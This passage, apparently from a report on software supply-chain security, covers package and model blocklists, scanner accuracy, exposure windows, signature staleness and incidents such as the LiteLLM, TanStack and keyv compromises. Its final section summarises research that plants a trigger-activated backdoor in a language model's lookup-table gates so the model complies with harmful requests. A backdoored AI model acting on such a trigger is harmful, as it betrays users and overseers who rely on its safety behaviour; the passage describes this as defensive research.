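GitHub defends publishing without review by arguing that a package is usually either hostile or not, and that hours matter when it is stealing credentials. This argument is good for a new package with a misspelled name, because almost nobody needs it and a mistake does little damage. It is weaker for FastAPI, where a mistake interrupts work at thousands of companies, although a real attack on a package like that would also do the most harm during a delay.

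PyPI gives more weight to reports from people it trusts. When attackers compromised the Telnyx package in March 2026, reports from this group triggered an automatic quarantine, which stopped further downloads without an administrator having to act. An administrator can lift a quarantine if the reports were wrong, so a quarantine can reasonably require less evidence than a permanent blocklist entry.

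The definition of "malicious" also varies between lists. OpenSSF (2024) includes packages that security researchers publish for research, some of which only show that an attack would have been possible. A company may still want to block these, but an alert about one hardly justifies replacing every password.

Sources can disagree within a single record. OSV's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026) lists three malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. One of them is 1.107.0, which appeared on PyPI on October 21, 2026. According to the main description, this version contains a credential stealer and a backdoor, and the description gives digests for the files responsible. The record also includes a malware report from Amazon on the same version, but the text of that report says Amazon found nothing harmful. The main description is much more convincing,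 because it names the files and anyone can compare them with the project's source code. But software that reads only the list of versions would miss the disagreement.

The other two versions in that record come from a different attack in March, but both attacks have the same identifier, MAL-2026-2144. A team that upgraded in March and then set its scanner to ignore that identifier might have received no warning in October.

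The maintainer of a wrongly reported package can appeal by opening an issue in OpenSSF's repository that names the package and versions. If the whole report is wrong, OpenSSF moves it to a folder for withdrawn reports. If only some versions are clean, it marks those as false positives. In the 2024 instructions, support for handling false positives was still to be confirmed. Maintainers also have to notice the report before they can appeal, and volunteers may first learn of it when their users' builds fail.

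### Several lists with one source

A cautious company might check several blocklists and trust a verdict more if they agree, but their agreement is little evidence if they copy from each other.

Google's open-source security team, for example, sent OpenSSF a short description of the first LiteLLM attack, which said that the malware sent secrets to an "attcker controlled domain". Safety's *Malicious code in litellm (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a commercial company's database, contains the same text, including the misspelling. A customer who checked both Safety and OSV would not have had two independent opinions.

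Separate advisories can also share a source. The Python community's advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), appeared on March 24. GitHub's advisory, which OSV's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) reproduces, came a day later with an almost identical opening sentence. Both advisories were right, but in May false reports from one automated system spread to many products through the same kind of copying.

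The labels in OSV's records help with this. If three databases all credit Amazon Inspector, a user can count them as one source. Two finders that each examined the package itself would be better evidence, especially if they used different methods.

### Scan results on Hugging Face

For models, users depend more on the hub's scan results than on public lists. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site runs every file through a malware scanner each time someone changes a repository, and shows a warning if it finds an unsafe file. A file with no badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't show that the file is safe.

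Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown results from VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with many antivirus programs. A file's page on the hub includes VirusTotal's verdict and, for an unsafe file, a link to the full public report.

Such a verdict could come from a fresh scan of the file or from a lookup of its digest among files VirusTotal has already scanned. VirusTotal (2025) doesn't specify which method the integration uses. A lookup returns no result for a file VirusTotal has never received, including an altered copy of a known file. A fresh scan covers new files too, but it finds only what the scanning programs can recognise. Hugging Face runs its own fresh malware scan at each change, so the hub doesn't rely on digests alone.

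VirusTotal also announced that it was adding tools made for model files, including PickleScan and ModelScan. Ali and Case note that Hugging Face's own check of pickle files already uses PickleScan, so two reassuring results on the same page may partly come from the same program.

### Malicious models that scanners missed

Ali and Case tested how much such programs miss. Their own system, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in a separate process and records the process's requests to the operating system, such as requests to open files or connect to the internet. It links each request to the step of loading or running the model that caused it, so that it doesn't attribute the machine-learning library's normal activity to the model. It then compares the requests with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. Half of the models took 12.3 seconds or less, and 90% took 35.5 seconds or less.

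ModelShield scanned 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. One gave an attacker remote control of the machine. That model had been online for three days without detection, and people had downloaded it 108 times.

The researchers then ran four existing scanners on the 41 models. The counts below follow from the percentages they report:

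| Scanner | Share detected | Models detected | Models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 12 | 29 |
| PickleScan | 56% | 23 | 18 |
| Fickling | 80% | 33 | 8 |
| ModelAudit | 93% | 38 | 3 |

These four scanners inspect files without running them. The comparison favours ModelShield because it covers only the 41 models that ModelShield found. A model that PickleScan caught and ModelShield missed would not appear in the table. So the figures show that the other scanners miss some malicious models, but not what share of all malicious models each of them catches.

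On the set of models that *PickleBall* used, ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed malicious code that never ran or did nothing harmful during the test. Ali and Case therefore recommend using it alongside scanners that read the file. ModelShield would also miss a backdoor that only changes a model's answers, because it watches for harmful requests to the operating system.

The scanners disagree so much partly because they support different file formats and use different lists of dangerous functions. A user who sees "no threats found" needs to know which scanner produced the result and whether that scanner supports the file's format.

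### Why a 1% error rate is too high

A scanner that flags more models will catch more malware, but malicious models are so rare that even a small rate of false alarms can swamp the real ones. Suppose that the 41 models were the only malicious ones among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, and that a scanner catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. There are 104,959 harmless models, so it raises about 1,050 false alarms. The share of its alarms that are correct is

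41 / (41 + 1,050) ≈ 3.8%

A person who investigated every alarm would find about 26 harmless models for each malicious one. The result improves quickly as the rate of false alarms falls:

| Harmless models wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,050 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 28% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 80% |

The true number of malicious models may be higher than 41, but it would have to be many times higher for them to make up more than a small share of all models. MalHug, an earlier system that Ali and Case describe, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, an even smaller share.

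Scanners have done much worse than 1%. Dark Reading's *One-Third of Popular PyPI Packages Mistakenly Flagged as Malicious* reports on Chainguard's analysis of the checks PyPI used at the time. Those checks caught 59% of malicious packages but also flagged about a third of popular packages. Ali and Case cite an earlier system that monitored models as they loaded, where 84% of the models it flagged were harmless.

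A scanner with many false alarms can still help an analyst choose which files to examine first, but it causes problems when its results go straight onto a blocklist. With a 1% false alarm rate, a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face would add about 33,000 harmless ones to the list, and users who ran into them would soon ignore it.

### Few public lists for models

Public blocklists cover packages far better than models. OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source* shows 226,534 entries for npm and 24,504 for PyPI, counting both malware and accidental flaws. Hugging Face isn't among the software sources it lists. OpenSSF's repository accepts only packages from sources OSV's format supports, so there is no obvious way to submit a report about a malicious model there.

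The security database that Nguyen, Le and Babar used had flagged 16,977 Hugging Face models, at least 0.5% of the models on the hub. That is more than ten times the share that ModelShield found to be malicious, though the two groups of models aren't directly comparable. Many of the flagged models are presumably suspicious or vulnerable rather than malicious, and a company that blocked them all would lose a lot of harmless models.

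A good blocklist for models would also be harder to maintain than one for packages. Package entries can use version numbers, but Hugging Face models usually lack them, so a model's entry would have to identify a particular commit or the digests of its files. People fine-tune, convert and quantize models and upload the results under new names. If the original had a backdoor, some of those copies would probably inherit it, and each one that did would need its own entry.

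## Staleness: how lists, signatures and removals fall behind

A blocklist entry can be correct in every detail and still come too late. The *exposure window* is the time during which users can get a malicious artifact and their checks don't yet reject it. For someone who relies on a blocklist, it consists of several delays:

exposure window = time to detect the artifact + time to publish an entry + time to update the user's copy of the list

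The window closes earlier if the registry removes the artifact first, but anyone who has already installed it then depends on a recheck of their installed software.

Suppose a researcher finds a malicious package two hours after its release, and a public list adds it half an hour later. A company that downloads the list once a day will get the entry 12 hours after that on average, so it is exposed for about 14.5 hours. If it rescans its installed packages once a week, it will take another three and a half days on average to find a copy that got through. Most of the delay comes from the company's own schedule, which it can change.

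Detection time varies far more than this example suggests. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, where it was downloaded 37,100 times. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a new detector that, in a trial on PyPI between March and June 2024, found 219 malicious packages that were in neither OSV nor the database of the security company Snyk.

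### GHAPPIER: gone in 36 minutes

On September 9, 2026, an attacker used a stolen key to take over the maintainer account of dforge-mcp, an npm package that connects AI systems to other software. Infosecurity Magazine summarises the investigation by the security firm CloudSEK. The attacker controlled the account for 105 minutes. The first malicious release, 0.2.20, was faulty and broke the package's installation. The next, 0.2.21, contained a previously unreported program called GHAPPIER, which let the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Version 0.2.21 was the latest release for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

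When CloudSEK published its report on September 20, neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an entry for the attack. Even an up-to-date copy of either list would not have blocked the package on September 9.

A faster list would have made little difference to someone who fetched it once a day. Imagine that an entry had appeared at the very moment of release. A user who installed the package at a random time in the window did so about 18 minutes after the release on average. The chance that their daily update fell within those 18 minutes is

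18 / 1,440 ≈ 1.2%

so about 99 of every 100 installations would still have gone through. Hourly updates would have stopped about 30%. A tool that looks up each package online at the moment of installation avoids this delay, but it still needs somebody to have found the malware and published an entry.

A late entry can still help find victims. CloudSEK advises treating any lockfile that pins version 0.2.21 as a sign of trouble. This is more reliable than searching the disk for the attacker's final program, which deleted itself as it ran. Speed still matters, because GHAPPIER ran only when someone started the installed package, and a team that hadn't started it could still remove it in time. The attacker's servers were still responding five days after the release was withdrawn.

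### LiteLLM: 119,000 downloads in two and a half hours

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM had a longer window and a far more popular target. The timeline below combines LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), its founders' later account in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026). FutureSearch, a company that used the library, was the first to report the malware to PyPI. PyPI gives durations rather than clock times, so the approximate times assume that it counted from the first upload.

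| Time on March 24 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report |
| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions |
| By 20:15 | PyPI has lifted the quarantine |

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI runs the servers, and a quarantine after 40 minutes would have come before anyone had reported a problem.

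People and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. If the downloads came at a steady rate, about 62,000 happened before the first report and most of the rest while PyPI was deciding how to respond. GitHub published its advisory the next day, after all of these downloads.

FutureSearch noticed the attack because of a bug in the malware. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs every time it starts. The malicious code started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and so on until an engineer's machine crashed. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

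PyPI's quarantine also stops users from installing clean versions of the project, in this case for several hours. The automatic quarantine of Telnyx a few days later was no quicker. The first report took 1 hour and 45 minutes to arrive, and the quarantine began 1 hour and 57 minutes after that, presumably because PyPI waits until it has enough reports.

LiteLLM had itself been compromised through an unpinned download. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner, ran in their build system and gave the attackers the password-like tokens they needed to publish on PyPI.

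### Copies that outlive the original

Removing an artifact from its source doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere. Programmers who use Go, Google's programming language, usually download packages through a proxy that Google runs. The proxy keeps copies so that projects still work if an author deletes the original, but this also preserves malware after its original is deleted.

In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) studied attackers who copied legitimate Go modules and added code that downloaded and ran a program whenever someone used the module. The researchers found 2,289 malicious versions. By August 2025, the GitHub repositories behind 1,586 of them had disappeared. The researchers had downloaded at least 1,577 of those versions (99.4%) from the Go module proxy in July.

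That comparison slightly overstates the case, because some of the repositories may still have been on GitHub in July. But 74 of them had already disappeared in June, and the proxy still supplied the malicious code from all of these in July. Checking digests doesn't help, because the proxy delivers exactly the bytes the attacker published. After the researchers reported their findings, Google dealt with 1,377 of the malicious versions and GitHub removed another 684 repositories.

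Malicious packages can remain on mirrors of PyPI after PyPI deletes them. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) looked for 2,035 malicious packages on 14 mirrors. The mirror at Tsinghua University in Beijing had 1,661 of them, or 82%. The paper attributes this partly to Bandersnatch, a common tool for running mirrors, which may copy new packages from PyPI without copying deletions. It also examined download records for 861 malicious packages and found that 72% were downloaded for longer after their discovery than before it, though some of these downloads may have come from mirrors and researchers.

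*IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that PyPI does not formally notify mirrors when it removes a package, and that more than 1,000 malicious packages were still on mirrors in 2024. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) made use of this delay by searching 23 mirrors of npm, PyPI and RubyGems for samples of malware that the registries had deleted. The mirrors may have improved since then, but a company that uses one should find out how it handles deletions.

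Copies also remain on users' machines. FutureSearch told LiteLLM's users to empty their pip and uv caches, because either tool could reinstall the malware from a saved copy. LiteLLM also warned people who had built a Docker image during the attack. A Docker image packages a program with everything it needs, so every machine that starts from an affected image gets the malicious version too.

When Hugging Face deletes a model repository, the files stay in the caches of everyone who has loaded the model, and copies under other account names stay online until somebody finds them. A company that recorded each model's digest at download can compare those records with each new version of the blocklist in seconds, without rereading terabytes of weights. To find quantized or fine-tuned copies, it also needs a record of which models were derived from which.

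### Old versions with valid signatures

Signatures can also go out of date, because the certificates behind them expire. Software that checks the expiry date too simply may then reject good files. In May 2019, a certificate that Mozilla used to sign Firefox add-ons expired, and Firefox switched off most users' add-ons, although nobody had tampered with them.

A *trusted timestamp* prevents this, as it does for Sigstore's short-lived certificates. A timestamp service signs a digest of the signature together with the current time, which shows whether the certificate was still valid then. Timestamps also help after a theft, because the thief would need the timestamp service's help to pass off a new signature as one made before the theft.

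A long-lived signature stays valid on software that nobody should use any more. Suppose Alice fixes a serious flaw in version 2.5 of widgets. Her signature on version 2.4 is still genuine. An attacker who controls Bob's mirror can't forge a new release, but can offer him version 2.4 as the latest. This is a *rollback attack*. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps sending Bob the list of releases from before the fix, so he never finds out that version 2.5 exists. A freeze attack also works against a blocklist, because a user whose copy never updates won't receive new entries.

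The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of academic research, protects against both attacks. A registry that uses TUF publishes four kinds of signed file:

| File | Contents | Example lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four kinds of file, and how many signatures each kind needs | 1 year |
| Targets | The names, sizes and digests of the artifacts | 3 months |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | 1 week |
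| Timestamp | The version number and digest of the current snapshot | 1 day |

Bob's software first updates its root file, which lists the keys to trust. It then downloads the timestamp file, the snapshot file, the targets file and the artifact, in that order, checking each one against the file before it. It rejects any signed file that has expired or has a lower version number than Bob's current copy.

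Suppose Bob's software receives version 57 of the timestamp file on Monday, valid until noon on Tuesday. The attacker then takes over the mirror and sends version 52, from before Alice's fix. Bob's software rejects it because 52 is less than 57. Resending version 57 works until noon on Tuesday, after which the software reports that the file has expired. The attacker can't make version 58 without the right key, so the freeze lasts a day at most.

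An attacker who steals the timestamp key can keep signing the old snapshot and prolong the freeze. But adding a malicious package requires the targets key, which the registry can keep on a computer with no internet connection. TUF also relies on the user's machine having an accurate clock and a record of earlier versions. A new user who has never seen version 57 might accept version 56 if it hasn't expired.

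TUF can also make removals take effect on mirrors. If the registry deletes a package from the targets file, users' software will refuse that package after fetching the new file, even if a mirror still supplies a copy. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its root of trust.

### Revoking a key that no longer exists

*Revocation* means withdrawing trust from something users had trusted. To revoke a long-lived signing key, its owner must tell every user to stop accepting it, and the news may reach them slowly, as happened with pip's users after the eMudhra incident.

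Sigstore's signing keys exist for only a few minutes, so there is usually no key left to revoke by the time someone discovers an attack. The signatures remain valid because the log shows that the attacker made them before the certificate expired. GHAPPIER's attestation is still in Sigstore's log, and CloudSEK says the malicious release would pass npm's signature check.

The maintainer therefore has to regain control of the account to stop the attacker from getting new certificates. Users also need a rule that rejects the signatures the attacker has already made. The rule could list the digests of the malicious files, or reject everything the account signed between two times. For dforge-mcp, a rule covering the attacker's 105 minutes would reject the malicious releases and still accept the legitimate ones from before and after. Such a rule is a blocklist entry, so it reaches users with the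 same delays as any other.

After the attack, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images with a long-lived key. It also published the digests of 20 earlier PyPI releases that it had compared with its source code and found clean. The list of digests works as an allowlist, so it is safer than a blocklist when it goes out of date.

### Waiting before installing

If detection usually takes hours, users can protect themselves by waiting a few days before they install a new release, a delay often called a *cooldown*. In *package managers need to cool down*, Nesbitt (2026) lists npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun, uv, pip and Poetry among the package managers that now have a setting for it. GitHub made a three-day wait the default for ordinary updates in Dependabot (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

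Waiting three days would have protected users from both GHAPPIER and the March attack on LiteLLM. The developer William Woodruff examined ten well-known attacks and found that eight had windows of less than a week. He estimated that waiting would reduce exposure by 80% to 90% (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that a wait could have kept most of the short-lived ones from reaching users.

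These figures probably overstate how well waiting works, because they come from famous attacks on popular packages, where many people are looking for malicious code. In the 2023 study of PyPI, 28% of the malicious packages took more than two months to discover. A week's wait would not have stopped those, or the credential stealer that stayed on PyPI for more than three years. GitHub also says that waiting does little against dormant backdoors.

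Delaying new releases seems to cause little everyday disruption. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company that made its developers wait seven days for new npm and PyPI releases. Its server refused 71 downloads in the first 12 days. The ones Jurković looked at were ordinary releases, so the developers lost some time and, as far as anyone could tell, avoided no attack.

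Delaying security fixes is a more serious problem, so Dependabot skips the wait when an advisory lists the installed version as vulnerable. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, notes similar exceptions in Renovate, another update tool, and in Hex, the package manager for Elixir. But a fix often comes out before its advisory, and until then these tools delay it like any other release.

*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt security fixes:

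| Use of Dependabot | Median delay |
|---|---|
| No sign of use | 110.6 days |
| Updates after an advisory | 73.2 days |
| Updates after every new release | 10.4 days |

The projects that updated after every release were the quickest because they didn't wait for an advisory. Dependabot now delays these updates by default. Three more days would bring their median to about 13 days, still far better than 110. For most teams, then, updating regularly matters much more than avoiding a short wait. A team whose program anyone on the internet can reach should still be ready to skip the wait for an urgent fix.

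A waiting period can also fail without anyone noticing. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found 135 early users of Dependabot's cooldown feature among 1,462 popular repositories, and most of them chose seven days. They excluded another repository whose owner had typed `default` instead of `default-days`, so its wait was zero. Nesbitt reports that the newest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error when they find a setting they don't recognise.

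The age of a release can be misleading too. Dependabot uses the commit date for components of GitHub's automated workflows, so code committed 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day wait. An attacker could also add a malicious file to an old release that users already trust. To prevent this, PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks*.

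A team can apply the same idea to models by pinning a commit that it first saw at least a week ago. The team should use its own record of when it first saw the commit, because whoever creates a Git commit can set its date to anything.

### Who goes first?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Cal Paterson objects to waiting periods before installing new releases. He argues that someone has to install a release before anyone finds out that it is malicious, so people who wait benefit from the misfortune of people who don't. If everyone waited a week, he says, everyone would discover the attack a week later.

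Woodruff replied that people who wait are relying mainly on security companies, which earn money by finding malware quickly. These companies can read a package's code or run it on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing. They would still do this if every ordinary user waited.

The reply is right about the Telnyx attack, where trusted researchers' reports triggered the quarantine. It fits LiteLLM less well, because the first report came from a company that had installed the malware. Scanners might have found it soon afterwards, but nobody can be sure. They could also miss a program like GHAPPIER if they install a package without starting it. So at present, waiting depends partly on other people installing the malware first.

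Paterson would prefer an *upload queue*, in which the registry holds every new release for a few days before anyone can install it by accident, so that scanners and volunteers could examine it first. This would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods, including someone who runs a single `pip install` outside a configured project. Debian already does something similar, delaying new packages by 2 to 10 days before they move into its testing version.

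Woodruff agrees a queue would be better but thinks registries would struggle to introduce one now that developers expect their releases to appear immediately. A queue would also need a way for urgent fixes to skip the wait, which attackers would try to use.

Paterson adds that the registry could notify maintainers of each release in the queue, so they could stop one they hadn't made. That would stop many attacks that use stolen publishing tokens. It might not have worked for LiteLLM, where somebody using the owner's GitHub account closed the public warning about the malware during the attack. If the attackers also controlled the maintainer's email, they would have received the notification too.

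## Why a validly signed artifact can still be malicious

A blocklist can take hours or days to catch up with a malicious release, but a user can check a signature in seconds. It is therefore tempting to let the signature decide, on reasoning like this:

1. The signature is valid, so the signer released exactly these bytes.
2. The signer is the real publisher.
3. The real publisher wouldn't release malware.
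4. So the artifact is safe.

According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, a valid signature proves that somebody had access to the signing identity during the build. It links the artifact to that identity but doesn't show that the identity's owner was using it. Users can compare the identity with the signer they expect, but names sometimes change hands, as in the npm flaw that let strangers take over old repository names.

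No calculation can check the claim that a publisher wouldn't release malware, because the claim is about people. npm's *Generating provenance statements* warns that provenance doesn't guarantee a package is free of malicious code. Trusting the publisher means assuming that it is honest, has kept control of its accounts and build servers, and knows everything the artifact contains. Several attacks since 2024 show how each assumption can fail.

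### Ultralytics: two releases with attestations and two without

The attack on Ultralytics, the computer-vision library, began with two pull requests (proposals to change a project's code). A flaw in the automated workflow that processed these proposals let the attacker run commands with the project's own privileges. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) shows that the maintainers had fixed a flaw of this kind in August 2024 and reintroduced it ten days later.

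The attacker used this access to tamper with cached files that the release workflow relied on. When the project built its next release, the package contained a hidden program that mined the cryptocurrency Monero on users' machines. The malicious code never appeared in the public source repository, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024).

Four malicious versions reached PyPI over the next few days:

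| Version | Available (UTC) | Duration | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | December 4, 20:51 to December 5, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Genuine |
| 8.3.42 | December 5, 12:47 to 13:47 | 1 h | Genuine |
| 8.3.45 | December 7, 01:41 to 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | None |
| 8.3.46 | December 7, 02:27 to 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | None |

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* explains that the project's real workflow built and published the first two malicious versions of Ultralytics, so their attestations were accurate. A user who checked for the right repository and workflow would have accepted both. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* adds that the second version was meant to fix the problem, so some people probably installed it as a precaution.

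For the other two versions, the attacker used an old PyPI token that was still available to the workflow and uploaded the files directly. PyPI allowed this because a project may use tokens alongside trusted publishing. These uploads had no attestations, and nothing in the source repository corresponded to them. A tool that expected attestations from Ultralytics could have refused to install them. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* similarly argues, for another Python project, that a lockfile that records attestations would make a direct upload look odd.

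Users noticed the attack because mining takes a lot of computing power. Google Colab, which runs Python programs on Google's machines, blocked some users' accounts, and others saw their processors running at full capacity. Somebody also noticed that the package on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub. Malware that copied passwords would have been harder to notice.

### TanStack: the right workflow, branch and builder

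TanStack is a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each. The most popular of these packages, @tanstack/react-router, had more than 12.7 million downloads a week. GitHub's *GHSA-G7CV-RXG3-HMPX* (2026) warns that the malicious versions stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys from machines that installed them.

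TanStack's account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces, describes an attack much like the one on Ultralytics. That morning, the attacker had opened a pull request, and a workflow that measured the size of the code ran the attacker's program. The program planted files in a cache that the release workflow also used. The attacker then removed the changes from the pull request and closed it, but the files stayed in the cache.

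Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the attacker's code stole the short-lived token that identified the workflow to npm, then used it to publish the malicious packages.

Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, gives the attestation for one of them, version 1.166.48 of @tanstack/router-generator. Here is how it would have fared in the checks that a careful user might make:

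| Check | What the user would find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | TanStack/router | As expected |
| Branch | main | As expected |
| Workflow | release.yml | As expected |
| Build platform | GitHub's own machines | As expected |
| Outcome of the workflow run | Failed | Suspicious |
| Unpacked size | 3.2 MB, up from 0.87 MB in a clean version | Suspicious |

Provenance tools don't normally check either of the two suspicious facts. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so the run failed and the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but new versions appeared on npm anyway. SLSA points out that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50. TanStack admits that it was lucky, since malware that didn't break the tests might have gone unnoticed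 for hours longer.

Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) recommends restricting trusted publishing to a particular workflow and branch. A branch restriction would have blocked the Red Hat attack in June, but the recommended restrictions wouldn't have helped TanStack, because the stolen token came from the right workflow on the right branch.

### How the attack reached Mistral

The TanStack malware was a *worm*, a program that spreads by itself. It looked up which other packages a victim maintained and published infected versions of them too. Snyk counted 373 malicious versions of 169 packages in this wave, including packages from the French AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs was another victim. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes an incident that affected the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

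Mistral (2026) found that the attack involved a developer's infected device. The malicious npm versions of its software did nothing, because they referred to a file that didn't exist. On Linux, however, version 2.4.6 of its Python package began collecting credentials as soon as a program imported it.

A provenance check that required an attestation from Mistral's own workflow would have rejected that Python release. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that Mistral's repository contained no commit, version tag or workflow run for 2.4.6, and that the upload had bypassed the usual trusted-publishing process.

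Snyk says the worm created attestations that looked valid for the npm packages it infected. However, a Sigstore certificate identifies the owner of the token used to get it. If the worm used a token stolen from project A to sign a package from project B, a user who checked for project B's identity would notice the mismatch. The check would miss the malware only if the token came from project B itself, as it did with TanStack.

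### keyv: malware in the source code

In the attacks on Ultralytics and TanStack, the official source code was clean, so anyone who compared it with the published package could have found the added files. That comparison would not have worked in August 2026, when attackers took over keyv, a small JavaScript data-storage library with about 620 million downloads in the preceding 30 days.

OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) describes how attackers gained control of a maintainer's account, added malware to the source repository and used the project's normal workflow to release version 6.0.0. The release's attestation correctly identified the repository and workflow. Because the malware was in the source, neither a level 3 build platform nor an independent rebuilder would have detected it.

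Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) compared this version with the last pre-release and found differences in only three files. Two were new and contained the malware. The third was the package's settings file, which now included a command to run the malware during installation. The library still worked, so a developer who tested it would have seen nothing wrong. But the change was small, and a second person reviewing it would have had good reason to ask why a storage library needed a large, scrambled program.

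Another of the attackers' changes to the repository carried GitHub's "verified" badge. According to Snyk, the badge showed that GitHub had signed the change but didn't establish that the maintainer had approved it.

In its report in the OSV record, Amazon calls keyv 6.0.0 a lookalike of the popular keyv package, but that version was an official release of the package. The mistake resembles the argument at the start of this section in reverse, as if the presence of malware showed that the release didn't come from the real publisher. A developer who relied on Amazon's description might check the package's name, find it correct and conclude that the warning was about something else.

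The same campaign went on to compromise more than 1,300 package versions, according to CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026). The table below compares the releases from all three attacks:

| Release | Where the malware entered | Attestation from the project's workflow | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | The build | Yes | Comparing the package with its source |
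| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | A direct upload | No | Requiring an attestation |
| TanStack's 84 versions | The build | Yes | Comparing the package with its source, or noticing the failed run |
| Mistral's Python package 2.4.6 | A direct upload | No | Requiring an attestation |
| keyv 6.0.0 | The source code | Yes | Reviewing the change to the source |

### Publishers who are dishonest or deceived

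Ultralytics, TanStack and keyv had honest maintainers whose projects were compromised. Better protection for accounts and builds could have stopped those attacks, but it can't stop a publisher who intends to release malware.

A malicious publisher can open an account, put malware in a public repository and get a genuine attestation for it. SLSA notes that attackers can't forge provenance from a repository they don't control, but attackers who publish under their own name don't need to.

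A patient attacker can gain trust by building a long record of good work. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux distributions. A contributor known as Jia Tan had spent more than two years doing useful work on the project, become a maintainer, and then signed and released the versions that contained the backdoor, so every signature came from an authorized maintainer. Reviewing the source was also difficult because, according to PyPI, the malicious code was hidden in a binary file that people couldn't easily read.

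A publisher can also sign something harmful without knowing it. This is a particular danger with models, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights.

In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into a part of the model that people might not think to check. Some recent models store part of what they have learned in large tables and use short sequences of tokens from the prompt to look up entries. A component called a gate determines how strongly each entry influences the model's calculations. The researchers trained only this part, so that the model would comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a certain trigger.

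They tested the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, and changed only 0.019% of its parameters. These were the shares of harmful requests that it answered:

| Set of harmful requests | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 47.8% | 0.9% |
| AdvBench | 64.0% | 0.0% |

The attack was far from reliable, and the researchers trained a separate version of the model for each set of requests. In a small model built to study the mechanism, the attack worked 96.6% of the time, and the model still did its ordinary task correctly on 99.6% of inputs. Closing the gates cut the attack's success rate to at most 0.32%, which confirmed that the backdoor worked through the tables.

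Fogel and colleagues also provide a tool that compares a model with a trusted reference copy before loading it. Both this tool and an ordinary signature over all the weights would detect changes made after the model's release. Neither would detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed it.

Suppose Northfield, the company in the earlier example, fine-tunes Heron from a base model that contains a backdoor. Northfield tests Heron, finds nothing unusual and signs it. Some backdoors survive further training, so Heron may still contain this one, even though the signature is valid, the provenance claim accurately identifies the base model, and everyone at Northfield is honest.

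The provenance claim could still be useful. If somebody later discovers the backdoor in the base model, Heron's users can see from the base model's digest in the claim that Heron may be affected, which they might otherwise never find out.

### What signatures and provenance still do well

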